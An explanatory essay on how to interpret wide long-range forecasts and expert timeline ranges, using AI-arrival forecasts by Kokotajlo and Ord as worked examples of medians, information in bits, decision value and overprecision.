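# How informative wide long-range forecasts are, and how to judge experts' timeline ranges

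## How a forecast of a date is stated

A long-range forecast of a date estimates, years or decades ahead, when some event will happen. People make such forecasts about fusion power and the end of oil, and lately they have made many about artificial intelligence. The evidence is usually thin, and experts who take the question seriously often answer with a range that spans decades. Such a range can still be informative, but how much depends on its width, on how sure the forecaster is that the outcome will fall inside it, and on what a sensible person would have believed before asking. Nobody can measure this without first knowing what kind of statement the forecaster has made, because people use the same words to make quite different statements.

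The simplest form is a point forecast, which gives one date or one number of years. A range, or interval, gives a lower and an upper bound that the forecaster expects the date to fall between. It also needs a stated confidence, which is the probability the forecaster gives that the date will fall inside the range. Without it, readers can't tell whether "the 2030s" means "almost certainly in the 2030s" or is only a guess. A common choice is 80%, with the other 20% split evenly, so that the event has a 10% chance of coming before the lower bound and a 10% chance of coming after the upper bound. Whether a person's 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time is a matter of calibration, which takes many forecasts to check. The fullest form is a probability distribution, which gives a chance to every possible date. Anyone who has the distribution can work out a point or a range from it, but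 can't work out the distribution from a point or a range, because many distributions share the same 80% interval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, publishes his forecasts as full distributions. One of them is for an AI system "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The philosopher Toby Ord described it, as it stood in March 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The curve has its peak in 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also split the probability by American presidential term, and adding up his figures gives most of the curve:

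| By | Chance that the system exists |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| the peak, in 2028 | 27% |
| January 2029 (end of the current term) | 28% |
| 2030 | 50% |
| January 2033 | 63% |
| January 2037 | 76% |
| after 2050, about 25 years out | 90% |

Forecasts like these apply only to a particular event and to the day they were made. In the same essay, Ord gives his own median as 2038, but he is forecasting "transformative AI". He defines this loosely as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is eight years from Kokotajlo's partly because they disagree and partly because they are forecasting different events. Even one forecaster's loose definition can cover several events. A reader of *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong objected that Ord's example thresholds (AI able to take over, half of people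 permanently unemployable, technological progress at twice the speed) might arrive years apart and would each need a separate distribution.

In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published soon after Ord wrote, Kokotajlo moved his median for the expert-level system about a year and a half earlier. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he and his colleagues added that their dates now assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The March figures still illustrate a distribution well, but they no longer reflect his current view.

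### Mode, median and mean

The mode is the date the forecaster considers most likely. The median, or 50th percentile, is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Other percentiles are defined the same way. The forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of happening by the 10th percentile and a 90% chance by the 90th, so an 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by their probabilities.

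On a symmetrical bell curve, the mode, median and mean coincide. Forecasts of a first arrival are seldom symmetrical, because the event cannot come earlier than today but can come a century later than expected. Kokotajlo's median is about three years after his lower bound and about twenty-one years before his upper bound. His cumulative probability rises by more than ten percentage points a year just before the median, but by only about one point a year between January 2037 and the 90th percentile. Statisticians call this thin stretch on the late side a long right tail.

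A long tail can make the mode, median and mean of a forecast differ widely. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (a lognormal distribution), the mode is e^(μ − σ²), the median is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). With an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years, σ is about 1.26, and the mode is one year, the median five and the mean eleven. Someone with this forecast could answer "next year", "in five years" or "in eleven years" and be summarising the same belief each time. Kokotajlo's actual curve peaks somewhat later than one year, so the lognormal fits it only roughly.

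The mode depends on how the calendar is divided. Kokotajlo's likeliest year falls in the current presidential term, but his likeliest term is the next one, at 35% against 28%, because it has four full years in which the event could happen.

Public reports of forecasts have already confused the mode with the median. By the time *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the story's original timeline because 2027 was still his mode and changing it would have been a nuisance. In January 2026, he and his colleagues complained in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared the old mode with newer median-based figures. They admitted that this was an easy mistake to make, since they had not reported their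 old medians very prominently. By their record, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years. Measuring from the 2027 mode instead overstates the delay by a year. The team has also been loose about the distinction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Lifland said that they had tried to write down what they thought most likely, and left it open whether that meant "the median or the mode or whatever".

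Forecasters may set a scenario earlier than their own median because a story told step by step tends to leave out delays. One reader of *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum compared this to estimating how long a project will take. He might say six months, even though the steps written out one by one would add up to four, because the six months include room for delays, some of which he cannot foresee. A scenario leaves out each particular delay because it is unlikely, even though some delay or other is quite likely.

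### When the event may never happen

A forecast has no finite mean if the forecaster gives any probability to the event never happening. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short LessWrong note on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas), describes two ways of treating "never". The first counts it as an infinite wait. If p is the probability of never and m is the average wait in years otherwise, the mean is (1 − p) × m + p × ∞, which is infinite however small p is. The second gives "never" no number, which leaves the mean undefined.

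The same note mentions a fix, the conditional mean, which averages only over the futures in which AGI arrives. This number can mislead when quoted alone, because someone who gives AGI a 90% chance of never arriving, but expects it in two years if it does arrive, has a conditional mean of two years.

Percentiles are better than averages for forecasts that include "never", because they depend only on the order of the outcomes, and "never" comes last. In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, voters placed themselves on a scale that ran from 2026 to 2300 and then to "later" and "never". The organiser could still report a median of 2035 for AI that does the intellectual work of human experts, even though a single vote for "never" would have made an average impossible to calculate. But a forecaster who gives "never" a 15% probability has no 90th percentile, so their 80% interval has no upper end, and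 one who gives it more than 50% has no median.

### What listeners hear

"2028", "four years" and "1 to 25 years" are all accurate descriptions of Kokotajlo's distribution in March 2026, and they leave very different impressions.

Kokotajlo thought it 73% likely that the event would not have happened by 2028. But a listener who hears "2028" will probably take it as a prediction that the event will happen that year, and will mark him wrong if it doesn't.

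"Four years" is the median, counted from 2026 to 2030, though the wait is closer to five years if measured to December 2030. In his Forethought essay, Ord guesses that almost everyone would take it to mean something like "between 3 and 5 years", and that most people treat a named year as the point after which they can complain that nothing has happened. Kokotajlo's own probability for the window from three to five years out is only about a fifth, judging by the difference of 22 percentage points between January 2029 and December 2030.

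The range "1 to 25 years" has the opposite problem, because it can sound as if the forecaster knows nothing. Ord imagines a clever policymaker who understands the distribution and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a 1 in 5 chance that it falls outside even that range. Ord calls this a pretty good summary but concedes that "no idea" undersells the content. It surely does, because a 63% chance by January 2033 is a definite and startling claim. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (July 2026), he recommended saying "We don't know" rather than naming any single year.

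It is less clear whether ordinary listeners can use a range. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Broad Timelines* wrote that he had tried telling friends it "could well be between 2030 and 2040", and that most of them seemed to find this pathetically vague. Ord suggested saying instead that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This keeps both dates, the first as a warning and the second as an expectation. Another commenter proposed giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and pointed out that Americans already read the range of test scores that colleges accept in much this form. The first commenter thought nine people in ten would find three numbers more confusing than two. These are impressions and anecdotes, and neither Ord nor his commenters cite an experiment on how people understand such ranges.

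### Measuring the width

The obvious measure of a range is its width in years, the upper bound minus the lower, but equally wide ranges can differ in how precise they are as forecasts. Kokotajlo's interval of 1 to 25 years is 24 years wide, and so is an interval of 100 to 124 years, but the second would be a remarkably precise forecast for an event a century away.

The width ratio, which is the upper bound divided by the lower bound, allows for this. Both bounds are counted as time from the day of the forecast. Kokotajlo's ratio is 25 and the distant interval's is 1.24. The ratio has no unit, so a forecast in decades can be compared with one in minutes. For example, a taxi driver's estimate of "20 to 40 minutes" has a ratio of 2. Using the ratio can also change how two experts compare. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100. That is four times as wide as Kokotajlo's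 in years, but its ratio, about 33, is only a third larger.

The ratio's weakness is that its denominator, the lower bound, may be close to zero. "2027" could mean any time from ten to twenty-two months after March 2026, and with the upper bound held at 25 years, that ambiguity moves Kokotajlo's ratio between 30 and about 14. The ratio also rises as the lower bound approaches. Suppose his bounds were exactly March 2027 and March 2051, and he never revised them. By September 2026 the ratio would have risen from 25 to 49, and a month before the lower bound it would be near 290, although the interval would still be 24 years wide and he would have learned nothing that made him less certain. On the date of the lower bound, the ratio would be undefined.

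Ratios can also mislead when comparing different people's forecasts. A commenter on the *Broad Timelines* post gave the 80% intervals for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for Lifland. The widths are fairly close, at 168 and 137 years, but the ratios of upper to lower bound, counted in whole years from 2026, are 169 and about 70, mostly because the lower bounds differ by a year. A large ratio is best read together with its lower bound. When that bound is less than a year or two away, the width in years and the upper bound are safer guides.

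### Three things people call "the experts' range"

So far, "range" has meant one person's interval, but when a newspaper reports that "experts expect this in 4 to 40 years", the range may mean something else.

A range may be the spread of several people's medians. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra (then at the funder Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil (then at the research group Epoch) gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. "4 to 40 years" is a fair report of how far they disagreed, but it has no stated confidence because it leaves out each person's uncertainty. If all three had said 13 years, the spread would have been zero, even if each of them had thought that anything from 2 to 80 years was possible.

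It may also mean the interval of a pooled distribution, which is one curve made by combining several people's. The usual method is to average, for each date, everyone's probability of arrival by then, giving some people more weight if they deserve it. The *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020) did this with distributions that LessWrong users had posted, weighted by readers' votes, and the pooled distribution had a median of June 2047. A pooled curve has percentiles like any other, so it has a proper 80% interval.

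The pooled interval and the spread of medians can differ a good deal. If the three 2023 forecasters are weighted equally, Kokotajlo's 50% chance by year 4 makes the pooled chance at least 17% by then, so the pooled 10th percentile must come before year 4. Erdil still has half his probability left at 40 years, which limits the pooled chance to 83% and puts the 90th percentile later than that. The pooled 80% interval is therefore wider than "4 to 40" at both ends, whatever the rest of their curves look like. This need not hold with six or more people, because half of one person's share is then less than 10%. In a survey of thousands, the most extreme medians can lie far outside the pooled interval.

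A pooled interval can also be wide either because each forecaster is very unsure or because each is certain of a different year. These cases call for different responses, and readers can tell them apart only by looking at the individual distributions.

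## What makes a forecast informative

A forecast can be informative because it gives a low probability to many dates that other people would have thought possible, or because it helps someone decide what to do. These two qualities often go together, but a forecast that spans decades can do well on one and badly on the other, so each needs its own measure.

### Content and probability

In the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Karl Popper (1957) argued that we should judge a theory by what it rules out. As a young man in Vienna, he had noticed that Alfred Adler's psychology seemed to explain every case. An Adlerian can say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime. The Adlerian can also say that a man who gives his life to save the child feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to attempt the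 rescue. Popper came to see this as a weakness because a theory that fits any behaviour gives no reason to expect one kind over another. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend, and astronomers watching the eclipse of 1919 might have found that it didn't. "The more a theory forbids, the better it is", Popper wrote. He also accused astrologers of predicting so vaguely that they could hardly fail.

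Claims that rule out more possibilities are also more likely to be false. Popper's example in *Conjectures and Refutations* is the claim that it will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday, which has more content than either half but is less likely to be true. Similarly, a forecaster who widens "2030 to 2035" to "2030 to 2060" makes a safer claim because it rules out fewer dates. Popper concluded that high probability can't be an aim of science, because scientists want theories with a lot of content. People who consult forecasters surely want both content and a high probability of being true, so a measure of content alone won't satisfy them.

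The philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, turned this inverse relation into numbers. They imagined a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. There are 64 possible results. "The first person is female" is true in 32 of them, and "the first is a young man and the second a young woman" is true in only 4. If p is the probability of a sentence before anyone has looked, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) sets out, their two measures of its content are

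cont = 1 − p

inf = log₂(1/p)

The second measure is in bits, and each bit halves the number of possibilities. If all 64 results are equally likely, the first sentence carries 1 bit and the second sentence carries 4. A sentence that is true in 63 of the 64 cases carries about 0.02 bits.

The same formula works for dates. Suppose an event is certain to happen in the next 100 years and every moment is equally likely. The forecast "within 100 years" then carries no information, "within 50 years" carries 1 bit, and "between 1 and 25 years from now" carries about 2.1 bits. Naming a single day carries about 15.2 bits.

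That last figure shows the problem with judging forecasts by their content, since someone who picks a day at random would beat every careful expert. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this consequence. In their theory a false sentence can be highly informative, and a self-contradictory one, which rules out every possibility, carries infinitely many bits. The philosopher Luciano Floridi replied that only true statements should count as information. But nobody can apply his test to a forecast until the date arrives, and a false forecast can still be useful. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The caterer would rather hear the false statement "there will be 201" than the true statement "there will be between 100 and 200".

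I think most people would agree, but only because 201 is so close to 200. "There will be 900" is just as precise and just as false, but a caterer who relied on it would lose a lot of money. Content depends only on how much the speaker has claimed, so to distinguish these two wrong answers we need to know how much harm each error would do.

Another hard case is a statement that adds nothing to what a perfect reasoner already knows. By Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information, because it follows from arithmetic alone. They had in mind an ideal listener who knows everything that follows from what he or she believes, and they allowed that a real person might learn a good deal from the equation. Similarly, a minister who had assumed something couldn't happen while he was in office may learn a lot from the forecast "It could be next year or 25 years away", even if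 it adds nothing for someone who has studied the evidence.

### Information gained over a baseline

Kokotajlo's forecast for an AI system as good as top human experts shifts probability from some dates to others without ruling any out. Even arrival in 2080 would not contradict it, because he leaves a 10% chance for dates beyond the upper bound of his 80% interval. To measure the shift, we need to choose a baseline for how probable each date was before the forecast.

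The usual measure is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Divide the future into periods, and for each one let p be the forecaster's probability and q the baseline's. The information gained is

D = Σ p log₂(p/q)

The term log₂(p/q) counts how many times the forecaster has doubled the baseline's probability for that period. If the baseline gave it 10% and the forecaster gives it 40%, that is two doublings, or 2 bits. If the forecaster gives it 5%, the probability has halved, and the term is −1 bit. D averages these terms, weighting each period by the forecaster's own probability for it. D is never negative, and it is zero only if the forecast matches the baseline. When a forecaster is certain of one period, D reduces to log₂(1/q), which is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure.

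Researchers in many fields use this formula. *Applications of information theory in plant disease management* (2008) uses it to measure how much a prediction changes a grower's beliefs. *Analysis of rainfall seasonality from observations and climate models* (2014) uses it to compare the share of a year's rain that falls in each month with an even spread. A place with equal rain every month scores zero, and a place that gets all its rain in one month scores log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits.

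Shannon entropy, the standard measure of spread, can be calculated for a forecast without a baseline. But *Information Flow in geophysical systems* (2026) explains that the version for continuous quantities can be negative, which makes it hard to read as an amount of uncertainty. It also depends on the unit. A bell-curve forecast of a date with a standard deviation of two months has an entropy of about −0.5 bits if time is in years and about 3.0 bits if it is in months. Relative entropy doesn't depend on the unit, because changing the unit affects the forecast and the baseline alike.

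The obvious baseline for a weather forecast is climatology, the record of what has usually happened at that place and time of year. *Quantifying the Predictability of ENSO Complexity* (2022) measures how much information El Niño forecasts add to climatology at each lead time. *On the visualisation, verification and recalibration of ternary probabilistic forecasts* (2011) does something similar for forecasts with three categories, such as below, near or above normal, and gives a score of zero to a forecaster who only repeats climatology. An event that has never happened has no such record, so forecasts of when it will first happen need a different baseline.

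How informative a forecast appears depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. A uniform baseline gives every year of the next century the same probability. Another option spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time, from 1 year to 100, so the stretch from 1 to 10 years gets as much as the stretch from 10 to 100. The table applies both baselines to Ord's split of Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term. Counting from March 2026, the terms end after about 2.8, 6.8 and 10.8 years.

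| Period | Kokotajlo | Uniform baseline | Bits gained | Log baseline | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 2.8% | 0.93 | 22.4% | 0.09 |
| To January 2033 | 35% | 4.0% | 1.10 | 19.3% | 0.30 |
| To January 2037 | 13% | 4.0% | 0.22 | 10.0% | 0.05 |
| Later | 24% | 89.2% | −0.45 | 48.3% | −0.24 |
| Total | | | 1.8 | | 0.2 |

Kokotajlo's forecast carries about 1.8 bits against the uniform baseline and about 0.2 against the logarithmic one. Someone who starts from the uniform baseline thinks there is an 11% chance that the system will exist by January 2037, so adopting Kokotajlo's 76% would be a huge change of mind. Someone who starts from the logarithmic baseline already thinks the chance is 52% and agrees with most of his forecast. To adopt it, they would mostly move probability from after 2037 to the next presidential term.

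These totals are slightly too low because using only four periods loses some detail. Splitting a period can raise the gain but never lower it. If the last row is split at 25 years, roughly where Kokotajlo puts his 90th percentile, the totals become about 1.95 and 0.23. The totals also assume that all of his "later" probability falls within the century. Both baselines have zero probability after that, so if he put any probability there, the gain would be infinite.

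Extending the baselines to 1,000 years avoids some of that problem, but it also raises the gain over the uniform baseline to about 4.3 bits and the gain over the logarithmic one to about 0.5 bits, even though Kokotajlo's forecast hasn't changed.

The choice of baseline can reverse which of two forecasts is more informative. A sceptic might give 5% to each of the three presidential terms and 85% to everything later. Against the uniform century, this forecast carries less than 0.02 bits, because it nearly matches the baseline. Against the logarithmic baseline, which makes arrival within ten years about as likely as not, it carries about 0.44 bits, more than twice as much as Kokotajlo's.

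### Choosing the baseline

Neither of these baselines is neutral. Someone who applied the logarithmic baseline anew every year since 1950 would always have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving between 1 and 10 years later, which looks much too high in hindsight. The uniform baseline would have given about 9% each time. That has been more accurate so far, but it gives someone in 2026 the same expectations as someone in 1950, regardless of what has happened since.

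Forecasters can count how often similar things have happened, but people disagree about which things are similar. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which is about whether AI will kill everyone rather than when it will arrive. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed humanity, which suggests a base rate near 0%. But there have also been about a dozen cases of one human-like species giving rise to a more intelligent one, and by his account the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a base rate near 100%. Alexander says LessWrong users call this "reference class tennis". He thinks choosing a base rate takes as much argument as any other approach to the question.

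His own advice is to give 50% to a statement one knows nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". This fails for dates, because if "the event will happen by 2030" and "the event will happen by 2060" both get 50%, the event has no chance of happening in the thirty years in between. Ignorance about dates has no single correct form. One person may have no idea which year it will be, which corresponds to the uniform baseline, while another may have no idea whether the wait is a few years or many decades, which corresponds to the logarithmic baseline.

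In practice, the best baseline is what the listener believed before hearing the forecast. How informative a forecast is therefore depends on who hears it, so a figure in bits means little unless the baseline is stated. The same expert's forecast can be much more informative to a newspaper reader than to the expert's colleagues.

The sum also weights each period by the forecaster's own probabilities, so it gives the information listeners would gain on average if those probabilities were right. A badly calibrated forecaster can therefore score very well on it. Once the date is known, listeners' actual gain is log₂(p/q) for the period in which it fell, an idea that leads to the log score. People who moved from the uniform baseline to Kokotajlo's forecast will have gained about 3.1 bits if the system arrives in the next presidential term, and lost about 1.9 bits if it arrives after January 2037.

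### What a forecast changes

Decision theorists measure information by how much it improves a choice. A forecast's value is the expected result of the option that looks best after you hear it, minus the expected result of the option you would have chosen without it, both judged by your beliefs after hearing it. If the forecast doesn't change your choice, it has no value for that decision, however many bits it carries. Before you ask an expert, the value of asking is the average of these values over all the answers you might get.

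Suppose a government can start a safety programme now or in five years, and the programme takes five years to complete. If it is complete when the event arrives, it prevents 100 units of damage. Starting now costs an extra 10 units. The start date makes no difference if the event comes within five years, when the programme would be unfinished either way, or after ten, when it would be complete either way. The choice therefore depends only on the chance that the event comes between five and ten years from now, and the government should start now if that chance is above 10%.

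Suppose the government starts with the uniform baseline over a century. The table compares that baseline with Kokotajlo's forecast and two made-up forecasts, each much narrower than his.

| Forecast (80% interval) | Width | Gain over uniform baseline, at least | Chance of arrival in 5 to 10 years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform baseline (10 to 90 years) | 80 years | 0 bits | 5% | Wait |
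| Kokotajlo (1 to 25 years) | 24 years | 1.8 bits | about 22% | Start now |
| 40 to 42 years | 2 years | 3.8 bits | at most 10% | Wait |
| 6 to 18 months | 1 year | 5.2 bits | at most 10% | Wait |

The 22% for Kokotajlo comes from interpolating between his published percentiles. His range is very wide, but it changes the decision. By his probabilities, the government gains about 12 units on average by starting now (22% of 100, minus 10). The two narrow forecasts don't change the decision, because in one the event is so far off that the programme can wait, and in the other it will almost certainly come before anyone could finish the programme. They might change other decisions. For example, a government that believed the event was 6 to 18 months away should look for something it can do in six months.

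The value of a forecast also depends on what the listener already believes. A government with the logarithmic baseline already gives the five-to-ten-year window a 15% chance and would start now without hearing from Kokotajlo, so his forecast has no value to it for this decision. But the choice of baseline matters less here than it did for the count of bits, because small differences matter only if they move the probability across the 10% threshold.

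The statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when you could imitate the second by randomly blurring the first's reports. An expert who can tell you the right year is better than one who can tell you only the right decade, because you can work out the decade from the year. But most pairs of experts can't be ranked this way. If one can tell only whether the event will happen in the next three years, and the other only whether it will happen after 2050, a government with an urgent decision should prefer the first and a pension fund may prefer the second.

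In his Forethought essay, Ord gives a real example of a five-year project, writing a book. He reckons a book takes about five years to have an effect, counting the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and for readers to absorb it. After his book *The Precipice* came out, he thought there wasn't enough time left to write another. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. He forecasts only about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of the value he would otherwise expect from it.

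On Kokotajlo's distribution, a book begun in March 2026 would keep about half its value, because there is about a 51% chance that the expert-level system he forecasts arrives first. This comparison is rough because the two men are forecasting different events. The book would still be the best use of an author's time if it had started out more than twice as valuable as the next best option. An author who heard only "2030" and treated it as a deadline would give up the book.

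### "No idea when it will happen"

Ord's imaginary policymaker sums up Kokotajlo's distribution as "no idea". That summary is wrong by about 1.8 bits if it means that every year of the coming century is equally likely. It is nearly right if it means that Kokotajlo can't tell whether the wait is a few years or several decades, because his distribution carries only about 0.2 bits beyond that. Ord is right that "no idea" describes the shape of the distribution better than "four years" does. But policymakers are likely to hear it as permission to do nothing for now, which is badly misleading, because the same distribution was enough to make the government in the example start its programme.

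In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls this third reading the safe uncertainty fallacy, the inference from "we have no idea what will happen" to "therefore, it'll be fine". He says people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, and points out that things sometimes happen soon even when you have no idea when they will happen.

Alexander mainly criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels and that nobody can foresee those of AI. Cowen called extinction "a distant possibility, just like every other future". Alexander replies by imagining that astronomers have spotted a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. People would have no idea what the aliens wanted, but they wouldn't conclude from this that the ship was harmless. Listing a hundred things the aliens might do and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't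 make the ship any safer, since the items on such a list are not equally likely or equally specific.

Cowen warns that people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into an illusion of predictability, and he may be right that long arguments add few bits. If so, that is a reason to stay close to one's baseline, but he would still need to show that the baseline is reassuring. In 2026, Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, about a well-known AI forecast that now looks some twenty years too late. He noted that critics had treated the forecast's flaws as a reason not to worry, even though an unreliable forecast can be wrong in either direction. He recommends treating fallible forecasts as small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty.

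A related mistake is to choose whichever date in the range is most convenient. In Forethought, Ord expects many government ministers to do this if an expert explains the uncertainty. A minister who would like AI to arrive in 2045 can point out, correctly, that experts think 2045 is credible. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts also find it credible that it won't.

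The mayor's case tests both measures. Suppose the volcano erupts once in a thousand years on average. A warning of 20% then carries about 1.3 bits, although the experts still think an eruption unlikely. If they had said they were certain it would not erupt, they would have sounded much better informed, but the message would have carried only about 0.001 bits, because the mayor was already nearly sure of that. The warning should also change what the mayor does. If moving people out costs less than a fifth of the losses it would prevent, the town should evacuate, even with an 80% chance that nothing happens.

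Ord also warns against waiting until the uncertainty goes away. Waiting makes sense if better information will arrive in time and delay does little harm. Ord thinks neither condition holds for transformative AI. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only knee-jerk responses will be possible. For the five-year programme, a warning helps only if it comes at least five years before the event, so a government that waits for proof is relying on getting that much notice. Waiting for proof might be sensible for a measure that takes a week.

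Ord advises planning for the whole distribution. A planner who treated Kokotajlo's most likely presidential term as certain would be ignoring the other 65%. Ord wants governments and academics to hedge more against early arrival, because that is when the world will be least prepared. But he worries that some people who already work on AI risk have gone past hedging and are betting on early dates. He points out that if transformative AI comes in 2035, there will be a different US president, the leading companies may have changed, and the public may feel quite differently about AI. Plans that depend on the details of 2026 may be useless by then, while slow projects such as founding a research field will have had time to produce results. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years would be right to stick with it about half the time.

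There is a serious argument for giving early dates more weight in planning than Ord does. A world that resembles the present one is easier to plan for, and early arrival may be more dangerous. Work that helps in a short time also often helps in a longer one, while a ten-year project is no use if arrival is only three years away. This argument is about what work achieves at each date, so someone could accept it without changing any of the probabilities in Ord's forecast.

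All this assumes that a forecaster should give probabilities even when the range is enormous, and some people have decided not to. In 2015, a market analyst was preparing a report on the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre composites in cars. Different reasonable assumptions gave answers that varied by a factor of more than a thousand. The analyst decided that no estimate would help anyone make a decision, so published none. The analyst explained this in the report's introduction, then set out the paths the market might take and how to respond to each.

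This was surely better than printing a single figure from the middle of the range. It was also informative, because a client who had planned around one figure would learn that the plan was fragile. But if a tiny market and a huge one called for different responses, the client still had to decide which to prepare for. That required some view of how likely each was, even if the analyst could not offer one. The government with the five-year programme is in the same position. If it doesn't start now, it is acting as if the chance of arrival in the window from five to ten years were no higher than 10%, even if no one has estimated that chance.

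## Why stated ranges are usually too narrow

The government in the five-year example took Kokotajlo's probabilities at face value. That is risky because people's ranges are usually too narrow for the confidence they state, which psychologists call overprecision. When researchers ask people for ranges they are 90% or 95% sure contain the true answer, about half of the ranges miss it. Most of the evidence comes from questions with known answers, but it also affects how much to trust ranges for the dates of future events.

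### How width should grow with confidence

The table shows how much a range must widen as the stated confidence rises. The first case is a quantity that follows a bell curve. The second is a lognormal waiting time with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years, roughly like Kokotajlo's forecast.

| Stated confidence | Bell curve: width in standard deviations | Lognormal: range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 to 12 years |
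| 80% | 2.56 | 1 to 25 years |
| 90% | 3.29 | 8 months to 39 years |
| 98% | 4.65 | 3 months to 93 years |

On the bell curve, a 98% interval should be nearly three and a half times as wide as a 50% interval. Widening the lognormal range from 80% to 98% adds 68 years to the upper bound but takes only about nine months off the lower bound. Someone who wants to be 98% sure that a range includes a distant date may have to give one that most listeners would find ridiculous.

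### What people do

In the classic experiment, reported in 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for 98% intervals for several uncertain quantities. About 2% of the intervals should have missed the true value, but 42% did. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) reports that warnings did little to make people widen their ranges.

Yaniv and Foster tested whether the way of asking made a difference. They asked three groups of 43 or 44 people the same 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest and the date of the first transatlantic flight. They gave the first group no confidence level. For each question, people in this group saw several scales divided into units of different sizes (for a date, these included decades and centuries) and marked one unit on one scale. They were told to answer as if a friend had asked in casual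 conversation. The second group gave 95% intervals. The third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error.

| Group | Typical width | Hit rate | Widening needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of scales | 11.4 | 55% | 9 times |
| 95% intervals | 13.2 | 43% | 17 times |
| Best guess, plus or minus | 12.9 | 45% | 15 times |

The first group's hit rate is inflated because the coarsest scale covered every possible answer, so answers on that scale could not be wrong. Without them, the hit rate falls to 46%. People who had to be 95% certain gave ranges about as wide as those of people chatting to a friend, and the differences in width were not statistically significant.

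Nobody in the 95% group was well calibrated. To be so, the person who came closest would have had to make every range five times as wide, and the median person seventeen times. If someone guesses that the United States has 200 to 260 million people, a range five times as wide runs from 80 to 380 million, and one seventeen times as wide runs from below zero to 740 million.

The factor of seventeen is larger than the hit rate alone would suggest. If errors followed a bell curve around the middle of each range, ranges that hit 43% of the time would need to be only about three and a half times as wide to hit 95%. But in the 95% group, 5.5% of the true answers lay more than ten widths from the middle of the range. The right multiplier depends mostly on these rare, very large mistakes, so it is hard to correct an expert's 95% range with a fixed one.

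Other researchers have tested how the requested confidence level affects the width of people's ranges. In five experiments, Teigen and Jørgensen (*When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, 2005) found that width stayed about the same across a wide range of confidence levels, whether the instructions gave them in numbers or in words. People therefore looked very overconfident when asked for 90% intervals and much less so when asked for 50% intervals. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern, in an essay on LessWrong, cite another study in which 99% intervals were statistically indistinguishable in width from 75% intervals, although on a bell curve they should have been more than twice as wide.

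People don't seem to believe their own ranges. Teigen and Jørgensen found that participants might put the chance that their 90% intervals were right at 50% or less, and that the actual hit rate was lower still. In an experiment that Dorst and Mandelkern describe, people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated, on average, that six were correct.

### Whether experts do better

Yaniv and Foster mention a study by Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker in which business managers gave 90% intervals for quantities in their own fields, such as petroleum and banking. Depending on the group of managers, 38% to 58% of the intervals contained the answer, about the same share as for lay people.

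Financial executives have done no better at forecasting the stock market. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 of their forecasts of stock market returns over ten years. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. That gap is large, even though there were fewer independent tests than the number of forecasts suggests. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, so one crash could make hundreds of people wrong at once.

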